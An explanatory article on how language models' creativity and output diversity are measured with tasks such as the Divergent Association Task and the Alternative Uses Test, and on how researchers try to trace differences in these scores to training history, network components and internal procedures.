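# Linking differences in language models' creativity to their internal computation

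## Creative output and the computation that produces it

Language models differ in how varied and original their output is. One model can list more unusual words than another, a finished chatbot can repeat itself where its earlier versions did not, and a single model can become more inventive when the prompt is reworded. Research on the internal causes of these differences tries to connect a measured difference in output to something identifiable in the model that produced it. It uses creativity tests from psychology, most of them written for people, and methods from interpretability research for examining and altering what a neural network computes.

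The Divergent Association Task (DAT) asks for ten nouns as different from one another as possible and scores them by their average distance in meaning. In *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?*, Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues (2026) gave the task to 55 models, 40 times at each of three randomness settings. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 came first with a mean score of 91.7, and Command R+, a 2024 model from Cohere, came fourteenth with 87.7. One of GPT-5.4's lists was "quasar, moss, anvil, melody, verdict, bacterium, glacier, silk, hunger, algorithm", and one of Command R+'s was "entropy, peace, hologram, echo, awareness, petrichor, capybara, insurrection, titanium, constellation".

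Individual lists from the two models look similar, but the full sets of 40 do not. At the lowest of the three settings, GPT-5.4's 40 lists contained only 98 different words out of 400, and "quasar" appeared in 39 of the lists. Command R+ used 351 different words, and its most common, "galaxy", appeared in seven lists. GPT-5.4, the model with the higher score, therefore had much lower output diversity, which is the degree to which a model's answers to the same prompt differ from one another.

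Schapiro and colleagues name three things inside GPT-5.4 that could account for its score: a memorised list of distant words, an algorithm that the network carries out, or a general capacity for distant association. They expect only the general capacity to carry over to other creative work. The algorithm starts from a random noun out of about 42,000 and repeatedly adds the noun least similar, on average, to those already chosen. Run as an ordinary program, it scored 94.1, against means of 81.1 for the models and 78.4 for people (the human figure uses one set of word vectors, the other two use three sets). A second list from the same setting shares only "quasar" and "algorithm" with the one above, so GPT-5.4 is not reciting a single memorised list, although its repetitions might suggest one.

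### What counts as creative

Definitions of creativity usually require both novelty and some kind of usefulness or fit. *Creative Priming* (Albalak, Gabriel and colleagues, 2026) cites the psychologists Runco and Jaeger, who define creative ideas as original and effective, and the philosopher Margaret Boden, who defines them as new, surprising and valuable.

Results on the DAT show why the second part is needed. In *Beyond Divergent Creativity*, Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle (2026) drew nouns at random from WordNet, a large lexical database, and scored them as if a model had written them. No model family they tested beat the random draws at any setting. Random nouns are far apart in meaning but serve no purpose, so a test that measures only distance cannot distinguish creativity from noise.

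Novelty also trades off against usefulness. The Alternative Uses Test (AUT) asks for unusual uses of a common object, such as a brick, and raters judge each use for originality and usefulness. *CreativityNeuro* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.49 between the two ratings for unmodified model answers. An intervention that makes a model's answers more original will thus tend to make them less useful, and anyone who measures only originality will miss the drop in usefulness.

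Novelty also needs a reference point. Boden separates what is new to its maker from what is new in human history. Albalak and colleagues study the former in language models because it requires only a record of the model's earlier output, whereas historical novelty is nearly impossible to verify. They also define creativity separately for single responses and for systems. A system is creative when it reliably produces responses that are individually creative and varied among themselves. GPT-5.4's lists do better individually than Command R+'s but are far less varied as a collection.

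Psychologists further divide creative thought into divergent thinking, which is producing many different answers to an open question, and convergent thinking, which is finding one answer that satisfies several demands at once. The Remote Associates Test measures convergent thinking. For example, the word that links "cottage", "swiss" and "cake" is "cheese". *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) found that convergent performance improved with model size but divergent performance did not. Zhuo, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity*, tested 35 models of 14 million to 2.4 trillion parameters and found that DAT scores rose with size, but by less and less. The two findings on divergent thinking conflict less than they seem to, because the first study measured the spread of meanings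 across answers and the second measured the distance between words within one list. Divergent thinking is also only one part of creativity, so results about it may not hold for creativity as a whole.

### How a transformer produces text

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into an embedding, a long list of numbers that one can treat as a vector. Vectors for related words tend to point in similar directions. The standard measure of this is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors u and v:

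cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. In an example from Zhuo and colleagues, "rosemary" and "prickle" are further apart than "shoes" and "soccer". The DAT applies this measure to vectors from a separate, fixed source, usually GloVe, which derives them from counts of how often words occur together. A high score therefore means that the words are far apart in that source's vector space, but the tested model may arrange the same words quite differently.

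Inside the transformer, each token's embedding begins a running vector, the residual stream, to which every layer adds its result. A layer has an attention part and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) block. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the update, here with h for the residual stream, a for what attention adds, m for what the MLP block adds and ℓ for the layer:

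h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + a(ℓ) + m(ℓ)

The attention part has several heads that work in parallel. Each head reads the residual streams of the current and earlier tokens, while an MLP block reads only the current token's stream, as *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) explains. *Failure by Interference* (2025) writes an MLP block's output as a sum of fixed vectors, one for each hidden unit, scaled by how strongly that unit responds, and each attention head also adds its own vector. A component is any head, MLP block or part of one.

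This additive structure makes many experiments on model internals possible. A researcher can remove one component's vector from the sum, let the rest of the network run, and see what changes. The result needs careful interpretation because later components take the altered stream as input, so their own contributions change too. Training sets the model's weights, which stay fixed while it runs, but the activations it computes at each layer and token change with the prompt.

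After the last layer the model converts the final residual stream into a score z for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, with a setting called temperature, T:

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T), with the sum over all tokens j

If one token's score is 2 higher than another's, the odds in its favour are about 7 to 1 at a temperature of 1. The odds rise to about 55 to 1 at a temperature of 0.5 and fall to less than 3 to 1 at a temperature of 2. The program that runs the model then draws a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again. In the DAT, the tenth noun can depend on the earlier nine only through attention heads, since no other component reads from earlier positions. This is true whether the model is working through a stored list or comparing candidates with what it has already written.

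Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token instead of drawing one at random. Chen and Ding (2023) used it in *Probing the "Creativity" of Large Language Models* to compare two older OpenAI models on the DAT. GPT-4 scored 89.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 80.8, a gap that random sampling cannot explain because greedy decoding does not use it.

Temperature's effect on DAT scores varies. Chen and Ding raised it from 0.1 to 1 and saw higher scores in every model except GPT-4. *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues, 2026) does report a rise for GPT-4, along with fewer repeated words, but over a range that extended to 1.5. Temperature acts after the network has computed its scores for the possible next tokens, so a comparison meant to reveal something about the network has to hold temperature constant. Temperature also does little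 to explain why "quasar" recurs, since the word appeared in all 40 of GPT-5.4's lists at a temperature of 2. Either its score is far above every other word's at some point in the list, or the service that runs the model ignored the setting, and an outside user can't easily find out which.

Training sets the weights in stages. Pretraining teaches a network to predict the next token across a very large body of text and produces the base model. Post-training is all later training. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on example prompts paired with good responses. Preference optimization trains it on pairs of responses and makes the preferred one more probable relative to the other. Reinforcement learning has the model generate responses and makes those that receive a high reward more likely. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at some point during training.

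### Three differences and three kinds of answer

GPT-5.4 and Command R+ are separate models, and differences between models can be large. Haase, Hanel and Pokutta (2025), in *Has the Creativity of Large-Language Models peaked?*, ranked 14 models against 8,907 people on the DAT. Llama 3.3 70B averaged the 82nd percentile and DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B the 23rd. Differences between two such models are the hardest to explain from their internal computation, because the models differ in size, training data and training method all at once, and a given attention head in one has no counterpart in the other.

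Two checkpoints of one model are easier to compare, because they share an architecture and their components correspond one to one. Schapiro and colleagues gave the DAT to five base models and their instruction-tuned versions. The mean score rose from 77.4 to 81.4 with tuning, although Qwen2.5 7B's score fell. The number of different words across 40 lists fell from 296 to 97. Checkpoints from early in pretraining are harder to test because they can barely follow a prompt. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) instead had them choose the three most different words from a list of ten.

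The last comparison is between different prompts given to the same model. In tests by Haase and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged the 78th percentile when the prompt named the Divergent Association Task and the 49th when it described the task without naming it. For the small DeepSeek model, naming the test lowered the result from the 33rd percentile to the 23rd. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues raised the scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 by telling them to vary the etymology of their words. A model's weights don't change with the prompt, so whatever causes the difference in scores must be in the activations.

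An explanation of any of these differences can identify a cause in training, identify a part of the network, such as a set of heads on which the score depends, or describe a step-by-step procedure, such as the greedy word-picking algorithm. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) gives the first kind of explanation for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. The model's reasoning version lost 62 percent of the base model's diversity of meaning at supervised fine-tuning, and the paper links this loss to training examples that came from only two teacher models.

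*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) sorts interpretability work in a related way, using the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels: the problem a system solves, the algorithm it uses and the physical machinery that runs the algorithm. A procedure belongs to the second level and a part of the network to the third. Training history falls outside the scheme because it concerns how the system came about.

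Answering one of the three questions does not answer the other two. If OpenAI compared its checkpoints and found that "quasar" became dominant during preference optimization, it would still be unclear which components now favour the word, and whether the rest of the list comes from memory or from comparison with the words before it. If removing a single attention head cut GPT-5.4's score by ten points, the head's role would still be unclear. It might hold part of a memorised list, compare candidates, or carry the instruction that the words should be unrelated, and removing it would lower the score in each case. Knowing the procedure would not show where in the model it runs either, because the greedy algorithm can run on a laptop without a transformer.

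The base and instruction-tuned pairs show the same gap in real data. Instruction tuning raised the DAT score of Mistral 7B by 4.0 points and that of Llama 3.1 8B by 4.6. The tuned Mistral model used 15 different words in 40 lists, with "apple" in every one. The tuned Llama model used 236, and its most common word, "fjord", appeared in 19 lists. Similar training produced similar gains, but only Mistral's answers came close to a fixed list. Even for Mistral, the output does not show which components store the list. Finding them requires access to the weights, which OpenAI has not released for GPT-5.4. Most studies of creativity inside language models therefore use open models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

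## Choosing and measuring the difference to be explained

The search for a cause inside a model starts from a measured difference in output, so errors in the measurement carry over into the explanation. If two sets of answers differ mainly in length, a researcher who compares the activations that produced them may find the parts of the network that control length and mistake them for a source of creativity. The difference must also exceed the variation between runs of the same model, which is considerable on creativity tests.

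### Scoring the two tests

For a list of n words with vectors w(1) to w(n), the DAT score is the average distance over all pairs of words, multiplied by 100:

DAT = 100 × [2 / (n(n − 1))] × Σ (1 − cos(w(i), w(j))), with the sum over all pairs i < j

Suppose three words have pairwise cosines of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Their distances are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, which average 0.8, so the list scores 80. If human scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 78.26 and a standard deviation of 6.73, a score of 80 is 0.26 standard deviations above the mean, at about the 60th percentile.

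The standard procedure, which Nakajima and colleagues follow, scores only the first seven valid words of the ten. A valid word is a correctly spelled, single-word common noun in English, and they drop any response with fewer than seven. Seven words form 21 pairs, and each word belongs to six of them. If a word's cosine similarity with the other six averages 0.2, replacing it with one that averages 0.1 raises the score by 2.9 points. That change moves a list at the human mean from the 50th percentile to the 66th, but it adds less than three percentile points to a list that scores 90. The apparent size of a difference therefore depends on whether a study reports scores or percentiles.

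DAT scores also depend on the choice of word vectors. GloVe vectors partly encode how common a word is, which can inflate the scores of lists with rare nouns. Nakajima and colleagues instead used vectors from Sentence-BERT, a network that embeds whole sentences. The two sets of scores had a rank correlation of 0.73, which is high, but two models could still swap ranks. A DAT difference that appears with only one set of vectors is a poor starting point for studying models' internal computation.

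The AUT has no such formula. Psychologists score it for the number of uses, the variety of categories, originality and sometimes detail. Human raters can judge originality, but large studies often use a model instead. Haase and colleagues used OpenScoring, a transformer-based system, to estimate the originality of each use. They asked every model for 100 uses of objects such as a fork or an umbrella and compared the results with those of 151 people.

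Model judges are least reliable for the comparisons that creativity research needs. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers to open-ended prompts and compared them with scores from language models, reward models and prompted judges. Agreement with the human ratings dropped both when the answers were similar in quality and when the raters disagreed with each other. Part of the first drop is statistical, because correlations shrink when the range of quality narrows. Even so, model judges are weak tools for deciding which of two competent answers is more original.

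### Differences between models and between runs

Haase and colleagues ran the DAT 100 times on each of their 14 models. Individual scores ranged from below the 1st percentile of human scores to above the 99th. Only Llama 3.3 70B scored above the human average in every run. DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B's scores had a standard deviation of 24 percentile points. The published means and standard deviations imply that about 57 percent of the variance in percentiles was between models and 43 percent was between runs of the same model.

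The AUT separated the models much less. The models' mean scores ranged only from the 66th to the 78th percentile when the prompt asked for creative uses, and differences between models accounted for about a tenth of the variance. The rest came from differences among objects and among runs.

Comparing single outputs is nearly worthless because scores vary so much between runs. The typical standard deviation within a model on the DAT was 17 percentile points, so two equally able models would differ by more than 24 points in about one of every three single-run comparisons. With a hundred runs per model, the standard error of each mean falls below two points.

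The two tests also ranked the models differently. GPT-4o had the highest mean on the AUT but reached the 43rd percentile on the DAT, while Gemini Pro had the lowest mean on the AUT and reached the 78th percentile on the DAT. Across all 14 models, the correlation between the two sets of means is about −0.48. This is too few models to distinguish the correlation from zero, but the result gives no support to the idea that both tests measure one underlying ability. Finding an internal cause of a difference in DAT scores therefore explains only DAT performance, and any wider claim about creativity needs a second test.

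Haase and colleagues also report that only 3 of 1,061 AUT results reached the top 10 percent of human scores. However, each result appears to cover a set of up to 100 uses, and an average over many uses is rarely extreme, so this figure does not show that the models' best single ideas were ordinary.

### Whether the tests measure creativity

Random dictionary words, drawn as 500 lists of ten nouns each, matched or beat every model family on the DAT. In a second baseline, Nakajima and colleagues told the models to maximize their DAT score instead of giving the usual instruction to make the words as different as possible. Most families scored higher this way. Recognizing the test can therefore raise the score without improving a model's ability to connect distant ideas.

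In people, DAT scores correlate with AUT scores and stay stable when the same person retakes the test, but this evidence does not carry over to language models. A person cannot easily sample a dictionary at random, so a high human score probably reflects some skill at searching memory. A model might reach the same score by comparing meanings, by recalling advice about the test or by choosing words more randomly. So if an experiment raises a model's DAT score by altering its network, for example by changing its weights, the alteration may only have added noise to word choice.

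To penalize noise, Nakajima and colleagues devised the Conditional Divergent Association Task (CDAT). It asks for ten nouns that differ from one another but all relate to a cue word. For the cue "unity", Gemini 2.0 Flash gave a list that included "fragmentation", "harmony", "coalition" and "inclusion". Novelty is the ordinary DAT score of the list. Appropriateness is the average, over the words, of

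100 × (1 + cos(cue, word))

A model qualifies for the ranking if its average appropriateness over 539 cues is significantly higher than that of random nouns. Qualifying models are ranked by novelty, and every model qualified. Smaller and faster model families generally ranked higher, while larger ones chose words closer to the cue. Nakajima and colleagues suggest that training makes models more conservative, but describe this as a hypothesis that needs experiments. Reporting both appropriateness and novelty is more informative than the ranking, since a model can gain novelty just by choosing words further from the cue.

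### Similarity across models

Jiang and colleagues measured output diversity with 100 open-ended prompts from real chatbot conversations. They collected 50 answers per prompt from each model, converted every answer into a vector with an OpenAI embedding model, and averaged the cosine similarity between pairs of answers. The average for answers from the same model exceeded 0.8 in 79 percent of cases, and the averages between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models returned the same sentence when asked for a motto for a social media page about success.

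Whether 0.8 is high depends on the comparison. Answers to unrelated prompts have a similarity of about 0.1, but Jiang and colleagues give that figure only as a reference for the scale, because answers to the same prompt share a topic and a format. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter comparison, with pairs of answers to the same prompt that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 when a language model sorted the answers by idea and 0.72 when a clustering algorithm did. Between 20 and 32 percent of them exceeded 0.8, compared with 61 percent of the same-prompt pairs in one of Jiang and colleagues' experiments. The models' answers are still more similar than answers expressing different ideas would be, but by much less than the comparison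 with unrelated prompts suggests.

Neither study has a matched set of human answers. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect one for three prompts but gave up because they suspected language models had written most of the submissions. Without human answers, it is hard to call a preference for "time is a river" a defect, because people have used that metaphor since antiquity.

The metaphor prompt also shows how a summary can misstate what needs explaining. Jiang and colleagues plotted the answers in two dimensions and saw two main clusters, one around rivers and a smaller one around weaving. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label what time was compared to in each of 2,150 answers from 43 of the original models. Rivers appeared in 90.2 percent of the answers and weaving in 3.3 percent, and many rarer images made up the rest. A study of the models' internal computation should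 therefore try to explain why one image is so probable, rather than how models choose between two.

Models also seem to have become more similar to one another. Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, compared 68 models from 12 providers, released between March 2023 and July 2026. They grouped the models into nine successive periods and measured the embedding distance between answers from different providers. On the AUT, the mean distance fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40. On the 100 prompts from Jiang and colleagues' collection, it fell less, from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. To keep providers with many models from dominating, they repeated the analysis 1,000 times with one randomly chosen model per provider in each period, and the distance trended downward every time.

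The direction of the trend is thus fairly certain, but it is less clear what the trend reflects. Patel and colleagues took one answer per prompt from each model, did not control for length, and embedded each complete list of AUT uses as a single text. Newer models may have converged on similar ideas, or on similar list lengths and formats. The much smaller decline on the varied prompts does not rule out either explanation. The study also compares models from different providers, so it does not show that any single model became more repetitive, as Olmo 3 did during post-training.

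### Three measures of diversity

Studies of output diversity commonly use three measures, and the choice among them can reverse a result. Lexical diversity concerns words. A simple ratio of different words to total words falls as texts get longer, because longer texts repeat more. Expectation-adjusted distinct (EAD) corrects for this. It divides the number of different words, N, by the number one would expect after C random draws from a vocabulary of V words, where C is the total number of words in the text:

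EAD = N / (V × [1 − ((V − 1)/V)^C])

The same formula works for sequences of several words.

Semantic diversity is usually measured as the mean embedding distance, the average of 1 − cosine similarity over all pairs of answer embeddings. This is the DAT calculation applied to whole answers, without the factor of 100.

The Vendi score estimates how many distinct answers a set effectively contains. For n answers, one builds an n-by-n table of similarities with ones on the diagonal, divides it by n and finds its eigenvalues λ, which sum to 1. The score is

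Vendi = exp(−Σ λ(i) ln λ(i))

It equals 1 when all the answers are identical and n when every pair has a similarity of zero.

Measures of lexical and semantic diversity can easily rank the same texts differently. The sentences "Time is a river", "Time is a thief" and "Time is a fire" contain 12 words, of which six are different, so their EAD is about 0.5 with a vocabulary of 50,000. The sentences "Time is a river", "Hours flow like water" and "Moments drift downstream endlessly" contain 12 different words and have an EAD of about 1. The second set has twice the lexical diversity but less semantic diversity, because all three sentences compare time to flowing water.

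Mean embedding distance and the Vendi score can disagree too, even though both use the same similarities. Four answers that form two identical pairs, with a similarity of zero between the pairs, have a mean distance of 0.67 and a Vendi score of 2. If any two of the four answers instead have a similarity of 0.4, the mean distance falls to 0.60, but the Vendi score rises to 3.3 because no answer duplicates another.

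Schaeffer and colleagues found this kind of reversal in real data when they asked 15 models for metaphors about 12 topics. Time was the least diverse topic by the mean distance between answers from the same model, but one of the two most diverse by effective rank, a close relative of the Vendi score. Most of the answers about time stayed close to the river metaphor but varied slightly in many different directions.

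None of these measures is a count of ideas. When Schaeffer and colleagues told the models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, the average effective rank within a model rose from 17.4 to 28.9. The effective number of ideas, which they calculated from a language model's labels, went from 3.34 to 3.99, a change too uncertain to count as an increase. The labelling model also left many more answers unclassified under the new prompt, so the count may have missed some new ideas. The gain in effective rank could reflect new ideas or only new phrasing, and these may have different causes inside the network.

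### What to hold constant

Models sampled at the same temperature can still differ in randomness. If one model's scores for the next token are spread twice as widely as another's, it needs a temperature of 2 to produce the probabilities that the other produces at 1. The study by Haase and colleagues used each provider's default settings, which its journal version lists as a limitation, so some of the differences among the 14 models may come from those defaults. With open models, researchers can compute the randomness of the next-token probabilities directly and match the models on that.

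The wording of the prompt can greatly change how models rank. In Haase and colleagues' AUT results, GPT-4o came 12th of 14 when the prompt asked for practical uses and first when it asked for creative ones. A comparison between models should therefore give every model the same prompt, and preferably be repeated with several wordings. A comparison between prompts needs a control prompt that changes the wording without asking for creativity, because any rewording alters the activations.

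Answer length affects both the diversity measures and the activations. Schaeffer and colleagues' rewordings changed the median answer length to between 0.74 and 3.01 times the original. The prompt with the largest gain in diversity gave the shortest answers, so length cannot account for that gain, but other studies cannot assume the same. Researchers often average activations over all the tokens of an answer, and an average over 300 tokens can differ from one over 100 for reasons unrelated to creativity. They can avoid this problem by fixing the number of items in advance or comparing only answers of similar length.

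Quality needs similar control, since nonsense is diverse. Wadhwa, Singha Roy and colleagues (2026) built quality into the score of CREATE, a benchmark that asks models for chains of facts connecting two people or things. One question asks how the racing driver Sebastian Vettel is connected to a partner of Kelly Piquet. The score for a set of answers is

s = Σ γ^(i−1) × f(i) × d(i)

Here f(i) is the quality of the i-th answer, d(i) is its distance from the nearest answer already counted, and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later answers count. A first answer of quality 4 adds 4 points. With γ at 0.9, a second answer of the same quality at a distance of 0.5 adds 0.9 × 4 × 0.5, or 1.8. A false answer has a quality of zero, so it adds nothing.

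Two of the researchers also rated the creativity of answers to 105 of the questions. Their average ratings had a correlation of 0.55 with the score. Their agreement with each other was 0.62, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, so human judgment isn't a precise standard here either.

A score that combines quality and diversity is useful for ranking models, but it makes their differences harder to explain. With γ at 0.9, Gemini 3 Pro scored 10.4 and GPT-5-mini, at its highest reasoning setting, scored 10.2. But Gemini averaged 5.9 true chains per question, while GPT-5-mini averaged 15.3. The models reached similar scores in different ways, so a search for one internal cause of high scores would conflate them. It is better to measure quality and diversity separately and to compare diversity among answers of equal quality.

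Another problem is that models have often seen standard AUT and DAT items during pretraining, as Wadhwa and colleagues point out. Haase and colleagues suspect that this is why the models' AUT results are so uniformly good. A model that recalls published uses for a brick may still earn a high originality score, and an experiment on its internals would then show how it retrieves text from memory. Researchers can test for this by adding objects absent from published versions of the test. If a difference between two models disappears with the new objects, familiarity is a likely explanation. CREATE generates its questions from Wikidata, a public database of facts, so a model has probably seen the individual facts but is less likely to have seen the particular questions.

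### Access to the weights

Most of the strongest models, including GPT-5.4, are closed to outsiders, and their providers can also retire them. Schaeffer and colleagues lost access to two of their 15 models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and a preview of Gemini 3 Pro, because the providers retired them between the first round of data collection and a later check. A downloaded copy of an open model stays available and does not change.

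Closed models far outperform open ones on some tasks. On CREATE, OpenAI's closed GPT-5.5 averaged 22.6 true chains per question, while its open gpt-oss-120b averaged fewer than 6 and the open Qwen3 32B about 2. Most studies of models' internal computation use even smaller models. If strong models search for connections in a way that small ones cannot, experiments on small models will not reveal that mechanism.

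On other tasks, the open models show the effect at least as clearly. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, had the highest mean DAT percentile of the 14 models that Haase and colleagues tested. The 43 models that used the river metaphor in 90.2 percent of their answers all have open weights. In Schaeffer and colleagues' own sample, 15 closed models used it in 80.5 percent of answers. These two figures are not a fair comparison of open and closed models, because the prompts differed by one word and the closed models were newer. Still, the preference for rivers is present in open models, so researchers can study it in models whose internal computation they can inspect.

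Extending such a finding to a closed model requires a prediction about its output, which an outsider can test. If an experiment on an open model indicated that the preference for rivers depended on the word "time" itself, a prompt about "the passing of the years" should weaken that preference in both models. If it did, a shared mechanism would be more plausible, but two different mechanisms could still respond to the new wording in the same way.

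## What outputs alone can show about process

Different internal procedures can produce identical answers, so the answers may not show which procedure produced them. Philosophers call this problem underdetermination. Russin, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *From Frege to ChatGPT*, illustrate it with a toy language from the philosopher Gareth Evans, in which ten names and ten predicates make 100 possible sentences. Two speakers might both understand all 100, even if one knows the meaning of each sentence as a separate fact and the other knows the names, the predicates and a rule for combining them. Evans argued that we could tell the speakers apart by teaching them both one sentence with an unfamiliar name, because only the speaker with the rule would then understand that name with the other nine predicates.

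Different processes can also produce the same creative output. A couplet can read the same whether the model planned its rhyme or improvised it, and a word list for the Divergent Association Task (DAT) can earn the same score whether the model recalled the words from memory or chose them by comparing them.

### Two generators with the same score

Two programs can get the same DAT score through different processes. One stores ten distant nouns and prints them. The other runs Schapiro and colleagues' greedy algorithm from a fixed starting noun, so each choice depends on the words before it. If both print GPT-5.4's list, which begins "quasar, moss, anvil, melody, verdict, bacterium, glacier", and every pair of these seven words has a cosine similarity of 0.1, both score 90.

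Several obvious tests fail to distinguish the comparer from the reciter. Both produce the same list when run again, because the comparer's starting word is fixed. A random starting word would make the comparer's lists vary, but a reciter with a hundred stored lists would also give varied lists. Scoring with different word vectors would change both scores equally, since the words are the same. Asking for seven words instead of ten would shorten both lists in the same way.

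Banning a word is a better way to tell the two programs apart if the word comes early in the list. When the prompt forbids "moss", the reciter skips it and prints the other nine words as before, perhaps with a spare at the end. The comparer must choose a new second word, and all its later choices depend on that one, so the rest of the list can change. Banning the tenth word would not separate the programs, because each would replace only that word.

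Requiring a particular word is a more sensitive test. Suppose the list must begin with "lawyer", which has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with "verdict" and 0.1 with the other words. The reciter prints "lawyer" and then its stored list, including "verdict". One of the 21 scored pairs now has a similarity of 0.6, so the score falls from 90 to 87.6. The comparer avoids "verdict" and can stay near 90. The 2.4-point difference could easily be smaller than the variation between runs of a real model, but counting how many lists that begin with "lawyer" also include "verdict" is easy.

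Restricting the category also helps. If the prompt asks for ten kitchen objects that are as different as possible, the reciter's list is useless, while the comparer can apply its usual rule to fewer candidates. An unusual category, such as objects in a lighthouse, works better because the reciter may have a kitchen list too. No finite set of tests can rule out memory completely, because a large enough table of lists would pass them all. But the table soon becomes implausibly large, since storing one list for every pair of banned words from a set of 1,000 nouns would require 499,500 lists.

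A model could pass these tests without being a comparer. A third program might take each word from a different field, such as astronomy, law or music. It would never compare two words, but it would still drop "verdict" after "lawyer" because it had already used law. To tell this program from the comparer, a test needs words that are close in meaning but belong to different fields. After "judge", the field program could still choose "referee", which belongs to sport, but the comparer would avoid it.

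### Jump profiles

The order of a model's answers offers more evidence about its process than a total score does. When people list uses for a brick, they sometimes stay with one idea, such as breaking things, and list breaking a window, breaking a lock and cracking nuts. At other times they move between ideas, such as building a dollhouse and using the brick as a weight for exercise or as a coaster. Psychologists call the first pattern persistent search and the second flexible search.

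Nath, Dayan and Stevenson (2024), in *Characterising the Creative Process in Humans and Large Language Models*, drew this distinction automatically. They asked 220 students and eight language models for uses of a brick and a paperclip, and for names of animals. The models included GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. Each model did each task five times at each of 11 temperatures from 0 to 1.

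The method converts every answer into a vector, and a clustering algorithm groups the vectors into categories, 26 for the brick, 28 for the paperclip and 15 for animals. An answer counts as a jump only if it belongs to a new category and its similarity to the previous answer is below a threshold. Nath and colleagues chose the threshold so that the method agreed with at least 80 percent of the jumps and at least 80 percent of the non-jumps in a set of brick answers that Nath had coded by hand.

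A jump profile is the running count of jumps. For example, if the second and fourth of four answers are jumps, the profile is 1, 1, 2. The researchers sorted the profiles of each person's first 18 answers into three clusters. For the brick and the paperclip, persistent profiles had 7 to 12 jumps, mixed profiles 12 to 16, and flexible profiles 15 or more. The researchers then assigned each model profile to the nearest human cluster.

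Models and people did not differ significantly in their number of jumps with the brick and the paperclip, but the models were far more persistent than people when naming animals. GPT-4 Turbo was mostly flexible with both objects. Llama and Gemini were mostly persistent with the brick and flexible with the paperclip. Persistent and flexible people were about equally original, whereas the models' flexible sequences were more original than their persistent ones. An automated scorer rated originality but not usefulness, so some of the flexible sequences' higher scores may have come from unusable ideas.

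The number of jumps for the brick correlated with the number for the paperclip at 0.42 in people and 0.22 in models, so the two counts share 18 percent of their variance in people and 5 percent in models. A model's profile on one object is therefore a poor guide to its profile on another, which counts against treating persistence as a fixed trait. Errors in detecting jumps also make real differences look smaller. At the minimum accuracy of 80 percent, a sequence of 18 answers with 10 real jumps would average 9.4 detected jumps and one with 15 would average 12.4, so a difference of five shrinks to three.

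Temperature had no significant effect on the number of jumps for either object. This makes it less likely that flexible sequences result only from more random sampling, but it does not identify the procedure behind them. In the animal task, Google's PaLM and a NousResearch version of Mistral named animals only in alphabetical order, and Nath and colleagues excluded both models. An alphabetical list can go from "bear" to "bee" to "bison", so a model can produce a flexible profile without searching by meaning.

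In the study, people's and models' answers contained similar numbers of jumps for two objects. The Max Planck Society's *Creativity in Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the study for general readers, makes a broader claim than the data support, that people and models use similar creative strategies.

### Rival explanations of the same jumps

Psychologists had already disagreed about what jumps mean in people. In 2012 Thomas Hills and colleagues proposed that people search memory as animals forage for food, leaving a cluster of related words when it yields too little. Part of their evidence was that people take longest to produce the first word of a new cluster, as if they had stopped to look for one.

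Abbott, Austerweil and Griffiths, in *Human memory search as a random walk in a semantic network*, reproduced this pattern with a program that makes no decision to switch. Their network links each of 5,018 words to the words people associate with it. The program starts at "animal", follows links at random and reports each animal the first time it reaches that word. A walk through "animal", "dog", "house", "dog" and "cat" gives the list "dog, cat", with "cat" reached three steps after the first "dog". The program has no information about clusters, but animals in the same cluster lie close together in the network, so reaching a new cluster tends to take longer.

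*Towards a Path Dependent Account of Category Fluency* (Heineman, Koenen and Varma, 2024) reports that the random-walk and foraging accounts both predicted where people listing animals would switch between groups of related animals. Llama 2 7B's uncertainty about the next animal also predicted these switches. To distinguish the two accounts, the researchers generated 1,000 complete lists from each and measured their overlap with 141 human lists, counting shared single animals and shared runs of two or three. The random walk scored 0.079, a foraging model 0.122 and human lists 0.220. Llama 2 scored only 0.036, so a model can predict the switches in human lists without producing similar lists.

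The result favours foraging, but the foraging model had the advantage of using animal frequencies counted in the same 141 lists that served as the standard. An earlier version without those frequencies scored 0.062, below the random walk. *Optimal Foraging in Memory Retrieval* (Moore, 2025) also supports the foraging account, based on simulations with newer word embeddings.

Combining several measures can rule out explanations that no single measure can. *Comparing Semantic Navigation in Humans and Large Language Models* (Paris-Colombo, Cabral-Carvalho and Toro-Hernández, 2026) compared animal lists from 82 people with lists from GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at eight temperatures. The human lists had larger steps in meaning from one animal to the next, less predictable steps and a wider overall spread. The models' lists matched the human lists on one of these measures at some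 temperatures, but did not match on all three at any temperature. This counts against the idea that the models search as people do and only need a different temperature.

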